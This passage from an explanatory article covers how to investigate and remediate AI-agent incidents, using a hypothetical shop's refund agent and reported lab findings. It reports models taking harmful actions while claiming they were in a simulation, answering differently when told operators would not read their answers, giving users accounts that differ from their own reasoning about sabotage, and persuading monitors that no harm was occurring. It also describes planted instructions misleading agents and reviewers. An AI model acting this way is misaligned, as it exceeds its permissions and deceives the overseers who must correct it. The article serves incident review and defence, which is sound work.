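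Replays then tested whether the model's stated belief controlled its behaviour. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of the runs with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

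Asking an agent to explain itself has similar problems. The phrasing of the question can change the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Models also differ in how far their reasoning matches what they tell users. An earlier AISI test had models continue tasks in which a model had already reasoned about sabotage. Their reasoning didn't match what they told users in 65% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview and in 5–8% for two other Claude models.

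Anthropic still gives most weight to written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than interpreting replays or a model's internal activity. For the shop, copy 2's reasoning is a good source of possible causes to test. If it mentions an instruction from a manager, reviewers can look for that instruction and replay the task without it.

### Using AI to find the error

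A long task may produce more records than people can read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the source of failures in logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the logs with the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive error occurred. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step only 14.2%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) asked models to locate and classify errors in 148 records of agents' work, and the best model scored 11%.

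The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may do much better. But the gap between finding the agent and finding the step matters for a review, because a shop that knows only that the payment agent was responsible can't tell whether to repair its harness, its memory or its instructions. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript, which seems a sensible use of software whose conclusions may be wrong.

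AI is also useful for finding what else an incident has affected. After Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a case, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was a useful check on the method, but four are too few to estimate how many it might miss.

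The shop's search is small enough for staff to do by hand. They can list every agent that read the suspicious note, every refund those agents later issued and every sub-agent those agents started.

### Isolated agents, contaminated evidence and private data

Isolation can hide an agent from the people responsible for security. For example, companies' security software shows Claude Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which helps a review but isn't live monitoring. The shop can collect records from the harness, proxy and gateways, which all run outside the agent's microVM. A recorder inside the microVM would add detail about files and programs, but an agent that took control of the guest kernel could tamper with the recorder.

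A planted instruction that misled copy 2 may also mislead the model that reviews copy 2's transcript. Anthropic ran the same risk with the malicious prompt on its internal chat. An agent's own reasoning can also mislead the reviewer, even without an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reviewed written reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor that no real harm was occurring.

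The shop should store the evidence where its working agents can't read it. A reviewing model needs no refund tool, no network access and no credentials beyond permission to read a copy of the evidence. The shop can also run a second review that sees the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning. If the two reviews disagree, a person should read the original records. The second review can still encounter hostile text in a tool result, so neither review should be able to release the agent from quarantine.

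Full logs also contain customers' complaints, addresses and payment details. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decision records that reviewers need while minimising sensitive content. But redaction can remove evidence, because a planted instruction may be in the same email as the customer's address. One compromise is to keep a basic record of every task for a long time and the encrypted full text for a short time. After an incident, the shop can keep the full text of the affected tasks for longer and let only named reviewers open it.

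The shop can delete private text without breaking the log's hash chain if each entry contains a hash of the text instead of the text itself. Someone could still guess a short text, such as a phone number, and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the shop should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, store that value with the text and delete both together.

### Restoring, restricting or retiring the agent

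The decision depends on whether reviewers have found the cause, whether they can remove it and how much harm a mistake could do. A harness fault that swaps digits is the easiest case. Engineers can correct the code, run the same proposals through it and confirm that the order numbers match. The shop can then restore the agent and install the correction on the other three copies.

A planted note is harder to fix, because deleting it doesn't make the model less likely to follow the next one. The shop should find out how the note reached the payment zone and close that channel. It should then replay the task with several different planted notes, since an agent that ignores the original may obey another.

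An agent that makes no false requests in 100 replays could still have a true rate of about 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 100 replays roughly 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If similar hostile text reached the payment agent once a day, a 3% rate would mean about one false request a month. That request would be worth at most €200, and the payment service might refuse it, so the shop could reasonably restore the agent with its existing limits. The same rate would be unacceptable for a case agent that could send a customer's file to a stranger, so that agent should lose its outside contact before it is restored.

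Restricting the agent also makes sense if the cause remains unknown but its work is valuable. Copy 2 could look up payments and prepare refunds for staff to issue. The shop should set a date to review the restrictions and decide what evidence would justify lifting them, since routine approvals by staff don't show that the agent is safe.

Retiring an agent is better if it misbehaves on ordinary inputs and no enforceable limit would keep the harm acceptable. The shop should then retire all four copies, because the fault lies in what they share. Changing the model may help, but the replacement needs the same tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The shop should permanently disable a retired agent's identity and cancel its scheduled tasks, but keep the evidence in case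 someone later finds a false refund that the review missed.
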